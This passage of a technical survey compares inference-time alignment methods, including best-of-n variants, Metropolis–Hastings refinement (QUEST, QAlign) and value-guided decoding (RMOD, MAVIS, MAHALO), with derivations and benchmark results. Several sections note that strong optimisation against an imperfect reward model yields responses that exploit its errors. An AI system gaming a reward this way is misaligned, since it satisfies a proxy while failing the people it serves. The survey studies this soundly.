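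The results above take the reward as given. An earlier analysis found that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n is suboptimal for the average true reward, assuming the model's squared error is small. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead aim for a high win rate under the true reward and measure error by how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about pairs of typical base-model responses. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal in both the quality it reaches and the number of samples it needs. The measures match how developers train and test reward models on comparisons, but they are less suitable where the size of a failure matters, because a low rate of disagreement does not ensure a good average true reward.

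### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-n has one setting, the whole number n, and as n grows it approaches always returning the highest-reward response. Soft best-of-n adds a second setting, β. It also draws n responses, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives a plain draw from the base model. For any fixed β, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows.

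*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining error. For rewards between 0 and 1,

KL(t ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats takes 3 draws at β = 1, 367 at β = 0.2 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. A small β concentrates the target on the highest rewards, and those responses have to be in the pool before the method can pick them. The bound covers the worst case, though. A sharper version uses the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model. In Dymetman's five-response example, where half of the base model's responses are right, it guarantees an error below 0.06 nats at β = 0.2 with only 16 draws. No proof can improve the 1/n rate in general.

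Best-of-Poisson randomises n instead. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then run ordinary best-of-n with n = k + 1. Suppose the reward is the rank u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the best-of-n densities over the random n gives

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

The tilted distribution for the same reward is proportional to exp(u/β), so the two distributions have the same shape apart from the slowly varying factor μu + 1. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two distributions' average rewards, their KL divergences from the base model never differed by more than 0.007 nats.

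A developer can therefore smoothly adjust the strength of optimisation by changing μ, without training a policy for each β. Each prompt takes μ + 1 draws on average, but the number varies between prompts. Ordinary best-of-n is also nearly optimal for ranks once n reaches about 16, so the gain there is mostly finer control. The guarantee does not apply to raw rewards with a very uneven distribution, and soft best-of-n is the safer choice for them.

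### One pool, many weightings

Best-of-n samples responses without using the reward, so a developer can score one set of responses on every objective, store the scores, and apply any weights, thresholds or worst-case rule afterwards.

With two reward models, a pool of 64 responses requires 64 generations and 128 scores, and the same pool can be reused for every weighting of the two objectives. Drawing a fresh pool for each of eleven weightings would require 704 generations. Adding a third objective requires 64 more scores but no new responses. For each weighting fixed in advance, the response selected from the shared pool has exactly the same distribution as one selected from a fresh pool of 64. Reusing the pool also makes the weights more predictable for users. With two objectives, raising the weight on helpfulness can never select a less helpful response from the same pool, whereas with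 fresh pools it sometimes would by chance.

Many of the eleven weightings will select the same response from a given pool. A weighted sum can select only responses on the pool's Pareto front, and it may be unable to select some of those. If the two scores are independent and have no ties, the expected number of responses on the front is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 3.4 for 16 responses and 4.7 for 64.

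A more serious limit is that the pool may contain no response that is good on every objective. Suppose each objective has a pass mark that 30% of the base model's responses meet, and that passing one is independent of passing the others.

| Objectives | Responses that pass all | Chance that 16 draws include one | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.7% | 9 |
| 2 | 9% | 78% | 32 |
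| 3 | 2.7% | 35% | 110 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4% | 1,232 |

If 30% of responses pass the test for each objective and the objectives are independent, each added objective multiplies the number of draws needed by more than three. Real objectives are rarely independent. If the same responses tend to pass every test, fewer draws are needed, and in the extreme case adding objectives requires no extra draws. If the objectives conflict, more draws are needed, and there may be no responses that pass both of two tests, even if 30% pass each one.

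Reweighting the objectives doesn't avoid this problem. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it returns a member of any group at most n times as often as the base model does. With five objectives and 16 draws, it returns a response that meets all five at most 3.9% of the time. A developer can check for the problem with little compute by scoring a few hundred base-model responses and counting how many meet every objective. If almost none do, fixing the problem with a larger n takes a lot of compute, because the draws are independent and cannot build on a response that already meets four of the five objectives.

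### Choosing n and spreading a budget

The simplest way to choose n is to set a target and calculate the n required to reach it. A 95% win rate by the reward model's scores requires n = 19. If a fraction q of responses is acceptable, a 95% chance of finding one requires log(0.05)/log(1 − q) draws. Errors in the reward also limit n, because true quality can start to fall while the score still rises. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, is a method for finding the setting where that begins.

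A fixed n wastes draws on prompts where an early response was already excellent. Rewind-and-repeat, as Beirami and colleagues call it, instead generates one response at a time and stops at the first that reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of responses reaches the threshold, the method takes 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. It matches best-of-40's win rate with an average of 20.5 draws. But its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/w), which is 3.02 nats in this case, compared with at most 2.71 for best-of-40. Drawing one response at a time is also slow for the user. The choice between the two methods depends on whether saving computation or staying close to the base model matters more.

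Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, their rule estimates the rank u of the best response so far. The expected improvement in rank from N more draws is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

If the best response so far beats 90% of what the model would write, 16 more draws raise that share by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.08 points if it already beats 99%. The rule draws a second batch, of whatever size looks best, only if this gain outweighs the expected computation and waiting time. It predicts the waiting time from how long the first batch took, so it stops sooner when the server is busy.

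Jacobson and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, with 960 scored responses for each prompt. With no penalty for waiting, it matched the average rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. A version given the true ranks saved 25.0%, so much of the possible gain was lost in estimating u from a small batch. When one second of waiting was penalized as much as 100 generations and waiting time grew in proportion to batch size, the rule cut the combined penalty for generations and waiting by 28.2%, against 9.9% for a version that did not use the measured time. It saved nothing when batch size had no effect on waiting time. The 28.2% is close to a best case because the waiting times came from a formula that made them vary widely and gave the second batch exactly the same speed as the first, relative to its size.

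AdaBoN addresses a different problem, how to divide a fixed number of draws among several prompts. Raman and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts and 50 draws, where each draw has a 95% chance of success on one prompt and 5% on the other. Giving each prompt 25 draws solves an average of 1.72 prompts. Giving each prompt 10 draws, then using the other 30 on whichever is still unsolved, raises the average to 1.87.

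For real-valued rewards, AdaBoN first uses part of the budget to draw the same number of responses for each prompt. It fits a smooth curve to each prompt's rewards and estimates how much further draws would add. It then assigns the remaining draws one by one to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Because each extra draw for a prompt is expected to add less than the one before, this greedy method would be optimal if the estimated curves were exact. All the remaining draws can run in parallel.

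Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on 12 pairs of language model and reward model, using 50 batches of five prompts with a budget of 120 draws per prompt. It gave every prompt 90 draws and reallocated only the remaining 30 per prompt across the batch. Depending on the pair, it achieved a higher total reward than an equal split in a median of 54% to 62% of runs, where 50% would mean no advantage. By their measure, it performed as well as equal splits of about 150 draws per prompt, and its advantage grew with batch size. Jacobson and colleagues note that it doesn't help with a single prompt, because it still draws the full budget and takes two rounds to do so. It suits offline jobs with many prompts, while the two-batch rule suits a service that answers each user separately.

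## Refining a response step by step with Metropolis–Hastings

Unlike best-of-n, Metropolis–Hastings (MH) can keep the good part of a response and rewrite the rest. In *QUEST*, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a practical version for machine translation. Faria and Smith then adapted it into QAlign, which uses a reward model to steer a general language model.

### One step of the chain

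QAlign draws a complete response from the base model and then repeats four operations:

1. Pick one of the L token positions in the current response at random, each with probability 1/L.
2. Keep everything before that position and have the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new response, which has L′ tokens.
4. Accept it with the probability below, or else keep the current response.

min( 1, exp((r′ − r)/β) × L/L′ )

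Here r is the old reward and r′ the new one. The successive responses form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. The chain always accepts a better response of the same length. It sometimes accepts a worse response too, so it can leave a response that no single change would improve.

The rule follows from a balance condition. Once the chain's responses follow the tilted distribution t, moves from y to y′ must be exactly as common as moves back, so that t stays in place. MH ensures this by accepting with probability

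min( 1, [ t(y′ | x) × g(y | y′) ] / [ t(y | x) × g(y′ | y) ] )

where g(y′ | y) is the probability of picking this position in y and then writing y′. Let h be the beginning that the two responses share, s the old ending and s′ the new one. In the ratio of target probabilities, Z(x) and the probability of h cancel:

t(y′ | x) / t(y | x) = exp((r′ − r)/β) × p(s′ | x, h) / p(s | x, h)

The ratio of proposal probabilities contains the same two endings the other way up:

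g(y | y′) / g(y′ | y) = [ p(s | x, h) / L′ ] / [ p(s′ | x, h) / L ]

Multiplying the two lines cancels the base model's probabilities and leaves exp((r′ − r)/β) × L/L′. The base model still shapes the result, because it proposes likely endings more often. The factor L/L′ corrects for any given position being chosen less often in a longer response. Without it, the chain would converge to a distribution that favours long responses in proportion to their length.

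QAlign therefore needs only text and scores, so an API is enough if it lets the caller supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue. The cancellation works only if the new endings come from the same distribution p that appears in the target. If a different model wrote the endings, or the same model wrote them when prompted to revise its draft, the acceptance rule would need token probabilities from both distributions. The main version of QUEST also needs token probabilities, because its target is exp(r/β) alone, without the base model's factor. When Faria and colleagues compared the two targets on translation, quality was similar and the reward-only target gave slightly more varied output.

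Suppose a new ending lowers the reward from 1.2 to 0.7 and lengthens the response from 100 tokens to 120, with β = 0.5. The reward factor is exp(−0.5/0.5), or 0.368, and the length factor is 100/120, or 0.833. Their product is 0.307, so the chain accepts the worse response about 31% of the time. For the reverse move, the product is 3.26, which is above 1, so the chain always accepts it.

Faria and colleagues compared rewriting a whole ending with the single-word edits of earlier MH methods such as CGMH, generating 25,000 candidates for one example with each kind of proposal. Changing one token almost always lowered the translation's score, whereas a new ending raised it about half the time. Small random edits are also slow in protein design, where *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion* (2023) reports that MH with random mutations needs hundreds of thousands of steps to produce good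 samples.

### Two objectives in one chain

To steer toward two objectives, a developer can replace r with a weighted sum. Suppose the old response in the example above scored 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and the new one scores 0.4 and 1.0. With equal weights, the totals are 1.2 and 0.7, as before, and the acceptance probability is 31%. With weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, the total rises from 0.72 to 0.88. The product is then 1.15, so the chain always accepts the new response.

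The weights thus determine which response the next step starts from. A developer can reuse one best-of-n pool for every weighting, but a chain samples only from the target distribution it was run with, so eleven weightings normally take eleven chains. The method can also enforce a minimum score. If responses below the minimum have zero target probability, a chain that starts from a passing response rejects every candidate that fails. The chain hardly moves when few new endings pass.

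A small example shows how much keeping part of a response can help. Suppose a response has two halves of equal length, and each half independently passes its own test 10% of the time. Independent sampling takes an average of 100 responses to find one that passes both tests. A chain that rewrites from either the start or the middle with equal probability, with β so small that it never accepts a drop in the number of tests passed, needs about 48 candidates. Generating them takes as much work as 36 full responses, because half of the steps rewrite only the second half.

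The gain depends on which half of the response is good. If only the first half passes, the chain takes 32 more steps on average. If only the second half passes, it takes 49, the same as if neither did, because every new first half also replaces the second. So a response that meets four of five objectives is a good starting point if the fault is near the end, but a poor one if the fault is in the opening sentence.

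### Setting β, the starting point and the number of steps

How often the chain accepts depends on how widely the rewards vary relative to β. Faria and Smith chose β to give an acceptance rate of about 50%, using 128 samples from the training data of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. This gave β = 1 for a reward model they had trained on maths and β = 0.5 for a general one. They kept β = 0.5 for all five of their general benchmarks.

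β also defines the target distribution, so a value that keeps the chain moving with a 50% acceptance rate won't necessarily give the right balance between the reward and the base model. To get that balance, a developer should choose β by judging the responses it produces, then handle a slow chain by running it longer or changing the proposals. With several objectives, β also needs adjusting when the weights change. For example, the average of two uncorrelated rewards with equal spread has only 71% of the spread of either one, so β has to fall by 29% to keep the reward's influence the same.

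The starting response affects a short chain, but its influence vanishes as the chain grows longer. The usual remedy is to discard the early responses, known as the burn-in, and QUEST has a setting for this. QAlign starts from an ordinary draw. A developer could also start from the best of a few independent draws, which would save some of the early steps without changing the distribution the chain converges to.

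No formula gives the number of steps in advance. Faria and colleagues used 128 for translation and saw the average reward rise as the chain went on. Faria and Smith used up to 4,096. On average a step rewrites half of the response, so a chain of 1,024 candidates generates about as many tokens as 512 independent responses of the same length. But the steps have to run one after another. On a single GPU, Faria and colleagues needed about six hours to run QUEST on 2,000 source texts, compared with one hour for the same number of independent translations. Part of the extra time was spent running a large quality-scoring model, which had to score each candidate before the next step could begin.

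### How a stuck chain shows itself

A low acceptance rate is the most obvious sign that the chain is stuck. In QUEST, lowering β led to more rejections, and the chain could stay on one high-scoring translation for a long time.

A high acceptance rate can hide the same problem. Many of the candidates that QUEST accepted were repeats, because a cut near the end of a sentence leaves few likely ways to finish it. At low β, the accepted cuts also clustered near the end, so the chain kept revising the last words of a translation and never changed its opening. Suppose 10% of cuts fall in the first tenth of a response and the chain accepts 5% of those. The opening then changes once every 200 steps on average, even if the overall acceptance rate is 50%.

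The position of every accepted cut and the number of distinct responses are therefore worth recording along with the reward. Running several chains from different initial draws gives a stronger check. If their average rewards or openings still differ after many steps, at least one chain has not reached the target distribution. Agreement is weaker evidence that the chains have reached it, because they may all have missed the same rare kind of response.

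Faria and colleagues suggest running parallel chains, raising the model's temperature (which makes its choices more random), or picking late positions less often. The last two change the acceptance rule. If the developer raises the temperature only for proposals, the model's probabilities no longer cancel. If positions are not equally likely to be picked, the factor L/L′ becomes the probability of picking the chosen position in the new response divided by the probability of picking it in the old one.

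### Choosing one answer from the chain

A finished chain contains hundreds of responses, but a user usually wants only one. Returning the last response gives a single approximate draw from the tilted distribution, which will sometimes be poor. Returning the response with the highest reward would have the main weakness of best-of-n, because it would favor responses that the reward model overrates most.

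Faria and Smith select a final answer by measuring agreement among the responses in the chain. When a question has a short final answer, as in mathematics or multiple choice, they take a majority vote. For open-ended text, they return the response with the highest average similarity to all the others, using ROUGE-1, a score based on shared words. With 1,024 responses, this means comparing about 524,000 pairs, which is practical because ROUGE takes little computation. However, word overlap only roughly indicates shared meaning, so two good answers in different words get a low similarity score.

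Each time the chain rejects a candidate, the current response must get another vote. Suppose the target makes response A three times as likely as response B, and each step proposes switching to the other. The chain always accepts a move to A and accepts a move to B a third of the time, so it spends 75% of its steps on A. Counting only accepted moves would give A and B half the votes each, because those moves alternate between the two. The pseudocode in *QUEST* stores only accepted responses, although the paper's text gives the standard rule, so this detail is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

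Choosing a response by agreement can also undo a compromise between objectives. If 55% of the responses in a chain are cautious refusals and 45% are full answers, a vote between the two always returns a refusal. A user who shifts the weights slightly toward helpfulness may see no change until full answers become the majority, at which point the output switches completely. A developer who wants the mixture in the target distribution should return a single draw from the chain.

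### A fixed target and a moving one

More steps bring an MH chain closer to a fixed target, while a larger n keeps changing the distribution that best-of-n samples from. Faria and Smith assign each n an effective β by finding the tilted distribution whose most likely reward matches the typical best reward among n draws. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their approximation gives an effective β of 0.62 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for best-of-1,024. The match is rough because it captures the location of the best reward but not its spread, which shrinks as n grows while the tilted distribution's spread stays constant.

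With MH, a developer can therefore add computation without optimizing harder against the reward model. But the target distribution can still be a bad one. If β is very small, the chain converges to responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and running it longer makes it reach them more reliably.

Soft best-of-n also has a fixed target, so it is a closer competitor. If the chain always regenerates from the start, each proposal is a fresh response, and the two methods differ only in how they select from the same pool. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that MH's output distribution is then at least as close to the target as soft best-of-n's for any number of draws, measured by KL divergence in either direction or by several other standard measures. They mainly study combining several trained policies,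 but the proof also covers the tilted distribution.

MH's advantage over soft best-of-n depends on β. In Dymetman's example, where half of the base model's responses are right, the target at β = 1 is right 73.1% of the time. With four draws, MH reaches 72.4% and soft best-of-n 67.8%. At β = 0.2, the target is right 99.3% of the time, and MH reaches 93.3% and soft best-of-n 92.9%. The selection rule matters less at a small β because the main risk is that none of the draws is right, in which case both methods fail.

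QAlign and QUEST get beyond such a pool by rewriting the endings of responses. Faria and colleagues compared their chains with a separate pool of 512 independent translations of each source text. The chains shared no translation with that pool more often than independent samples of the same size did, and their average quality was also higher. Kurennoy and colleagues' theorem covers only complete redraws, so it gives no guarantee for these chains.

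### How QAlign compares with voting and DPO

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model and a reward model trained to prefer its correct solutions. They generated 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the chain grew, while best-of-n had a lower error rate for a time but then got worse. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses, and QAlign needed a large budget just to match majority voting, which uses no reward.

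The broader test used the 8-billion-parameter versions of TÜLU 3, an open family of models. Its developers trained the base model, TÜLU3-8B-SFT, on example responses. They also trained a version with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, and a reward model on the same preference data. The comparison is unusually clean because search and training start from the same model and use the same preferences. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per question. Weighted vote is a majority vote in which each independent draw counts in proportion to exp(r/β).

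| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

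QAlign has the best average and beats every other method that uses the SFT model on all five benchmarks. The evidence that it beats the DPO model is much weaker. The DPO model leads by 0.1 to 0.8 points on GSM8K, MMLU-Redux (a test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). QAlign's higher average comes from MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, where it leads by 2.2 points, and above all from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, where it leads by 6.1. Without TruthfulQA, QAlign averages 70.9 and the DPO model 70.7. The lead on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500, which is about the size of the sampling error in either score. These results suggest that QAlign beat the DPO model on TruthfulQA and matched it on the other four benchmarks.

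With few samples, the DPO model has a lower error rate than QAlign. As the number of samples grows, QAlign overtakes it, but only after the DPO model's majority vote has stopped improving. These comparisons exclude the computation used for DPO training.

The 13.6-point gap between QAlign and best-of-n overstates the value of MH. Best-of-n returns a single response, while QAlign takes a vote, and voting helps a lot on questions with one correct answer. A majority vote with no reward model scores 8.8 points above best-of-n. The reward and the chain together account for the remaining 4.8 points.

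The weighted vote isolates the chain's contribution better, since it combines a reward with voting but uses independent draws. QAlign beats it on every benchmark, though by only 0.3 points on MMLU-Redux. The IFEval result is odd, with the weighted vote scoring 49.5 and QAlign 75.4. With the same β, the two methods would converge to the same choice, so a gap of 26 points would mean that at least one of them was still far from its limit. Faria and Smith note that the weighted vote does poorly when the base model rarely produces high-reward responses. The chains may also have stayed close to the base model, whose plain vote scored 72.6, and so protected QAlign from a reward model that was a poor guide on this benchmark. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

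Each experiment also used a single reward, so the results don't show how a chain behaves when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, or whether it reaches the trade-off a user requests. Questions in four of the five benchmarks have a definite final answer to vote on, but the open-ended requests where such conflicts arise rarely do.

### Grammars, pairwise preferences and proteins

The same accept-or-reject step works with other targets, such as the power distribution, which needs no reward. When the objective is a strict format, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to valid outputs. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 ordinary samples followed the required grammar. A decoder that blocks every token that would break the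 grammar makes all outputs valid but distorts their relative probabilities. Their method uses this decoder to write the new endings and MH to correct the distortion. Because the decoder's distribution differs from the base model's, the acceptance rule here does need token probabilities.

The place where the chain cuts the text can also vary. One version cuts where the model was most uncertain, which might fix chains that only ever change their last words. The approach does not carry over directly to a safety threshold, because a typical reward model scores only finished responses, whereas a grammar checker can determine from the first half of a file whether a valid ending exists.

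A chain can even run without a reward model, on comparisons alone. An older alternative to the MH rule, due to Barker, accepts the new response with probability

t(y′ | x) / ( t(y | x) + t(y′ | x) )

when the proposals are symmetric. If the target is proportional to exp(r), this equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(r′ − r))), which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers the new response. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses this identity with a vision-language model as the rater. The method changes one attribute at a time, shows the rater both versions, and moves to whichever it picks. Each comparison thus serves as one complete accept-or-reject step.

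When a language model writes new endings in place of symmetric proposals, the same rule leads to the tilted distribution at β = 1, as long as the responses have equal length. When the lengths differ, the rule needs the correction L/L′ again, so the comparison alone is not enough. The rater's choices must also vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the rater always picked the better response, the chain would reduce to hill climbing and never accept a worse response.

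Iterative Lookback Monte Carlo refines a sequence while it is being generated. The method comes from *Steering Sequence Generation in Protein Language Models* (Calvanese, Lombardi and colleagues, ICML 2026), which works with models that write proteins as sequences of amino acids. It extends a sequence a little, refines what it has so far with MH, and then extends it again. This should help with frozen openings, because the chain can revise the early part before much of the sequence depends on it. The target is the most varied distribution that keeps a given level of sequence quality and of the desired property.

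The method produced proteins with predicted melting temperatures up to 12 °C higher than alternatives did with the same amount of computation, and its samples were more diverse than those of standard generation at equal quality. Calvanese and colleagues object to retraining because of the computation it requires, but their abstract compares the method only with other ways of sampling from a frozen model, so the 12 °C gain doesn't show whether a retrained model would do better or worse. The melting temperatures are also predictions, which makes them a proxy reward. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* criticises most earlier work on steering protein models for optimising such proxies or relying on large labelled datasets, since real projects often have only a few hundred laboratory measurements.

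## Steering while the response is being written

Best-of-n and QAlign score only complete responses, so they waste computation finishing responses that the first sentence has already spoiled. Guided generation scores unfinished text and drops weak candidates early.

### What partial scores save

In the earlier example, each half of the response passes its own test 10% of the time. Passing both tests took as much text as 100 full responses with independent sampling and 36 with MH. If a program can test each half as soon as it is complete, a search can draw first halves until one passes, then do the same for second halves. This takes an average of 10 draws per half, or as much text as 10 full responses.

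Choosing piece by piece also optimises the score more strongly than choosing among whole responses. Best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely and has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the base model. A search that divides the response into 15 blocks and keeps the best of 16 candidates for each block generates the same amount of text, but it can make a response up to 16¹⁵ times as likely, and its KL limit is about 27.5 nats. The search can therefore reach responses that best-of-16 would almost never draw, but errors in the scores can also shift its output further.

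The tilted distribution determines what a partial score should be. Let h be the text so far and z a possible next piece, which can be a token or a longer block. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with h and z gives

t(z | x, h) ∝ p(z | x, h) × E_p[ exp(r(x, y)/β) | x, h, z ]

where the average is over the base model's ways of finishing the response. With exact averages, generating one piece at a time would produce exact samples from t. A real system has to predict the averages with a trained model, or estimate them by finishing the text several times.

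Many systems predict the average reward instead, which is easier to learn but gives a different target. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their average rewards are equal, but at β = 0.2 the average of exp(r/β) is 6.1 times as high for the uncertain opening, because later choices can still steer toward its good ending.

### Training a model to score unfinished text

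A value model reads a prompt and the beginning of a response and predicts the final reward. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, train one by sampling complete responses from the base model and scoring them with a reward model. The value model V then learns to predict the final score from every beginning y₁…y_t of the response, by minimising

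Σ_t ( V(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x, y) )²

They used 4 responses per prompt on two of their datasets and 16 on the third. The base model stays frozen, but each objective needs a trained value model as well as a reward model. Changing the weights between objectives requires no further training, but a new objective or a repaired reward model requires another value model before the search can use it. Best-of-n could use the new reward model immediately. Replacing the base model also makes the value models less accurate, since they predict how one particular model tends to finish its responses.

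Training a value model can save enough compute at inference to make up for the compute used in training. *Value Augmented Sampling For Language Model Alignment And Personalization* trained a value model on samples from a frozen language model and reported results comparable to best-of-128 with less inference compute.

A process reward model scores the steps of a response, such as the lines of a mathematical argument. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get training labels for one. In mathematics, a common method finishes the solution several times from a given step and labels the step correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. This is lenient, because one lucky completion can get a nearly hopeless step labeled correct. Shen and colleagues add a bonus when a completion is correct,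 shrink the bonus for steps far from the end, and average over several completions. Their model's score therefore reflects both the quality of the step and the chance of eventual success.

Labels for subjective qualities are harder to get. To label how engaging a maths explanation is, Shen and colleagues sample several completions and have a language model, calibrated on human ratings, judge each one. A step gets a positive label if the judge approves of most completions. Finishing a tutoring conversation would require a real student, so the judge rates the unfinished conversation directly, which gives noisier labels. For general questions without clear steps, they apply a reward model trained on complete responses to partial ones, although it was not trained to distinguish a bad response from an unfinished one.

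Small errors in any of these scores can add up. If a search makes 20 choices and each has a 5% chance of dropping the only good continuation, the search keeps a good continuation through all 20 only 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) finds that backtracking, which lets the search delete recent text and try again, can reduce this buildup of errors. The analysis assumes that the value model is already reasonably accurate, and does not establish when standard training makes it so.

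### One value model per objective: MAVIS and RMOD

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small value model for each objective. When the base model answers a prompt, the user sets a weight for each objective, and the weighted values raise or lower the base model's probabilities for what comes next. Training alternates between updating the value models and improving the policy they define, and each round should not lower the KL-regularised objective.

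*PARM* argues against separate scorers of this kind. Running several of them takes more compute at inference, and because each is trained without information about the others, their combination can miss the balance the user asked for. It proposes a single reward model that takes the user's preferences into account. In contrast, Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS reaches a better Pareto front than a single value model conditioned on preferences, and a better one than methods that fine-tune one model per objective and combine them afterwards. The size of the advantage is less clear. The benchmark site Wizwand lists win rates for MAVIS of 67.5% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 52% on SafeRLHF, but it does not identify what MAVIS was compared against.

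RMOD needs no weights from the user. Son and colleagues set it up as a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximise the weighted reward and an opponent chooses the weights to minimise it. At each step the base model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens, and the value models score every candidate on every objective. RMOD then looks for the weights w that minimise

log E_p[ exp( λ · Σ_g w_g V_g ) ]

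where V_g is the predicted reward on objective g and λ has the role of 1/β. Apart from the factor β, this is the β log Z formula for the highest achievable value of the KL-regularised objective. The opponent therefore picks the weights under which even the best policy does worst. The problem is convex, so a few steps of gradient descent suffice. RMOD appends the candidate with the highest weighted value and calculates new weights for the next block.

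The weights are nearly equal when λ is small, but a large λ puts most of the weight on the weakest objective, which was harmlessness in the HH-RLHF experiments.

This procedure protects a policy's average outcome, and it can choose a different response from the one whose lowest score is highest. In the four-response example, the opponent does best with equal weights because A and C mirror each other. RMOD would then select A or C, whereas comparing lowest scores directly selects B. In a long response, recalculating the weights partly offsets this, since a block that hurts safety leads to more weight on safety in the next block.

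Son and colleagues tested RMOD on HH-RLHF with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model. GPT-4o scored each response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a response won if its lower score beat the lower score of the base model's response. The trained models in the table used equal weights for the two objectives.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Seconds per 100 tokens |
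|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Guided generation, equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 | 3.14 |
| GRPO | 54.6% | 336.1 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 52.8% | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Most of the gain comes from guidance. Choosing the weights adversarially adds only 1.5 points, which is about the sampling error in each win rate with 1,024 test prompts. RMOD's advantage was larger on the reward models' own scores, where it was up to 20% ahead of the other guided methods. The trained models are weak baselines. DPO barely moved from the base model, while GRPO moved so far that its penalty can have had little effect, so the table doesn't show what training would achieve at a reasonable distance from the base model. RMOD takes ten times as long per token as a single pass, and more than three times as long as best-of-16.

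Son and colleagues tried blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens on HH-RLHF, and shorter blocks gave higher worst-case win rates. On UltraFeedback, with five objectives, blocks of 16 and 32 tokens worked best. Son and colleagues suggest that value models are poor at distinguishing between very short blocks. On the same dataset, equal weights improved the other four objectives but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety with little loss elsewhere. In a test with up to ten objectives, RMOD's worst-case reward remained higher than that of equal weights, but both fell as the number of objectives grew.

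### MAHALO: guided decoding on a trained model

MAHALO, the system Shen and colleagues built around their process reward models, also trains the language model with DPO, using one shared network with a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. A user can mix the heads' token scores in any proportions. During generation, the language model writes several candidates for the next step, a process reward model picks one, and generation continues from there.

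The table shows scores multiplied by 100. The trained model mixes its heads equally. In the guided columns, the process reward model targets the objective named in the row.

| Objective | Frozen | Frozen, guided | Trained | Trained, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: accuracy | 68.5 | 79.9 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| Maths: engagement | 51.3 | 71.9 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 64.0 | 71.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
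| Tutoring: engagement | 33.8 | 46.6 | 45.1 | 54.2 |
| General questions: helpfulness | 57.5 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 71.7 |
| General questions: honesty | 30.4 | 46.9 | 36.9 | 52.0 |
| General questions: truthfulness | 19.0 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 36.3 |

Combining the two approaches gives the highest score in every row, though the guided frozen model is almost as accurate. Shen and colleagues conclude that search suits rewards that a program can check, while subjective rewards benefit mainly from training. Their maths results fit this conclusion well. Guidance raised accuracy by 11 points, while training raised it by 1 to 4 points, depending on how they generated the untrained model's answers. Training improved engagement far more than guidance did.

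The other results fit less well. Guiding the frozen model beat training in six of the seven rows, including the subjective objectives of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Guiding for honesty alone gave higher scores than the trained model on all three. But Shen and colleagues used trained reward models both to guide these responses and to evaluate them, so the search can raise its scores by exploiting those models' errors. The results for general questions are therefore weak evidence for either approach.

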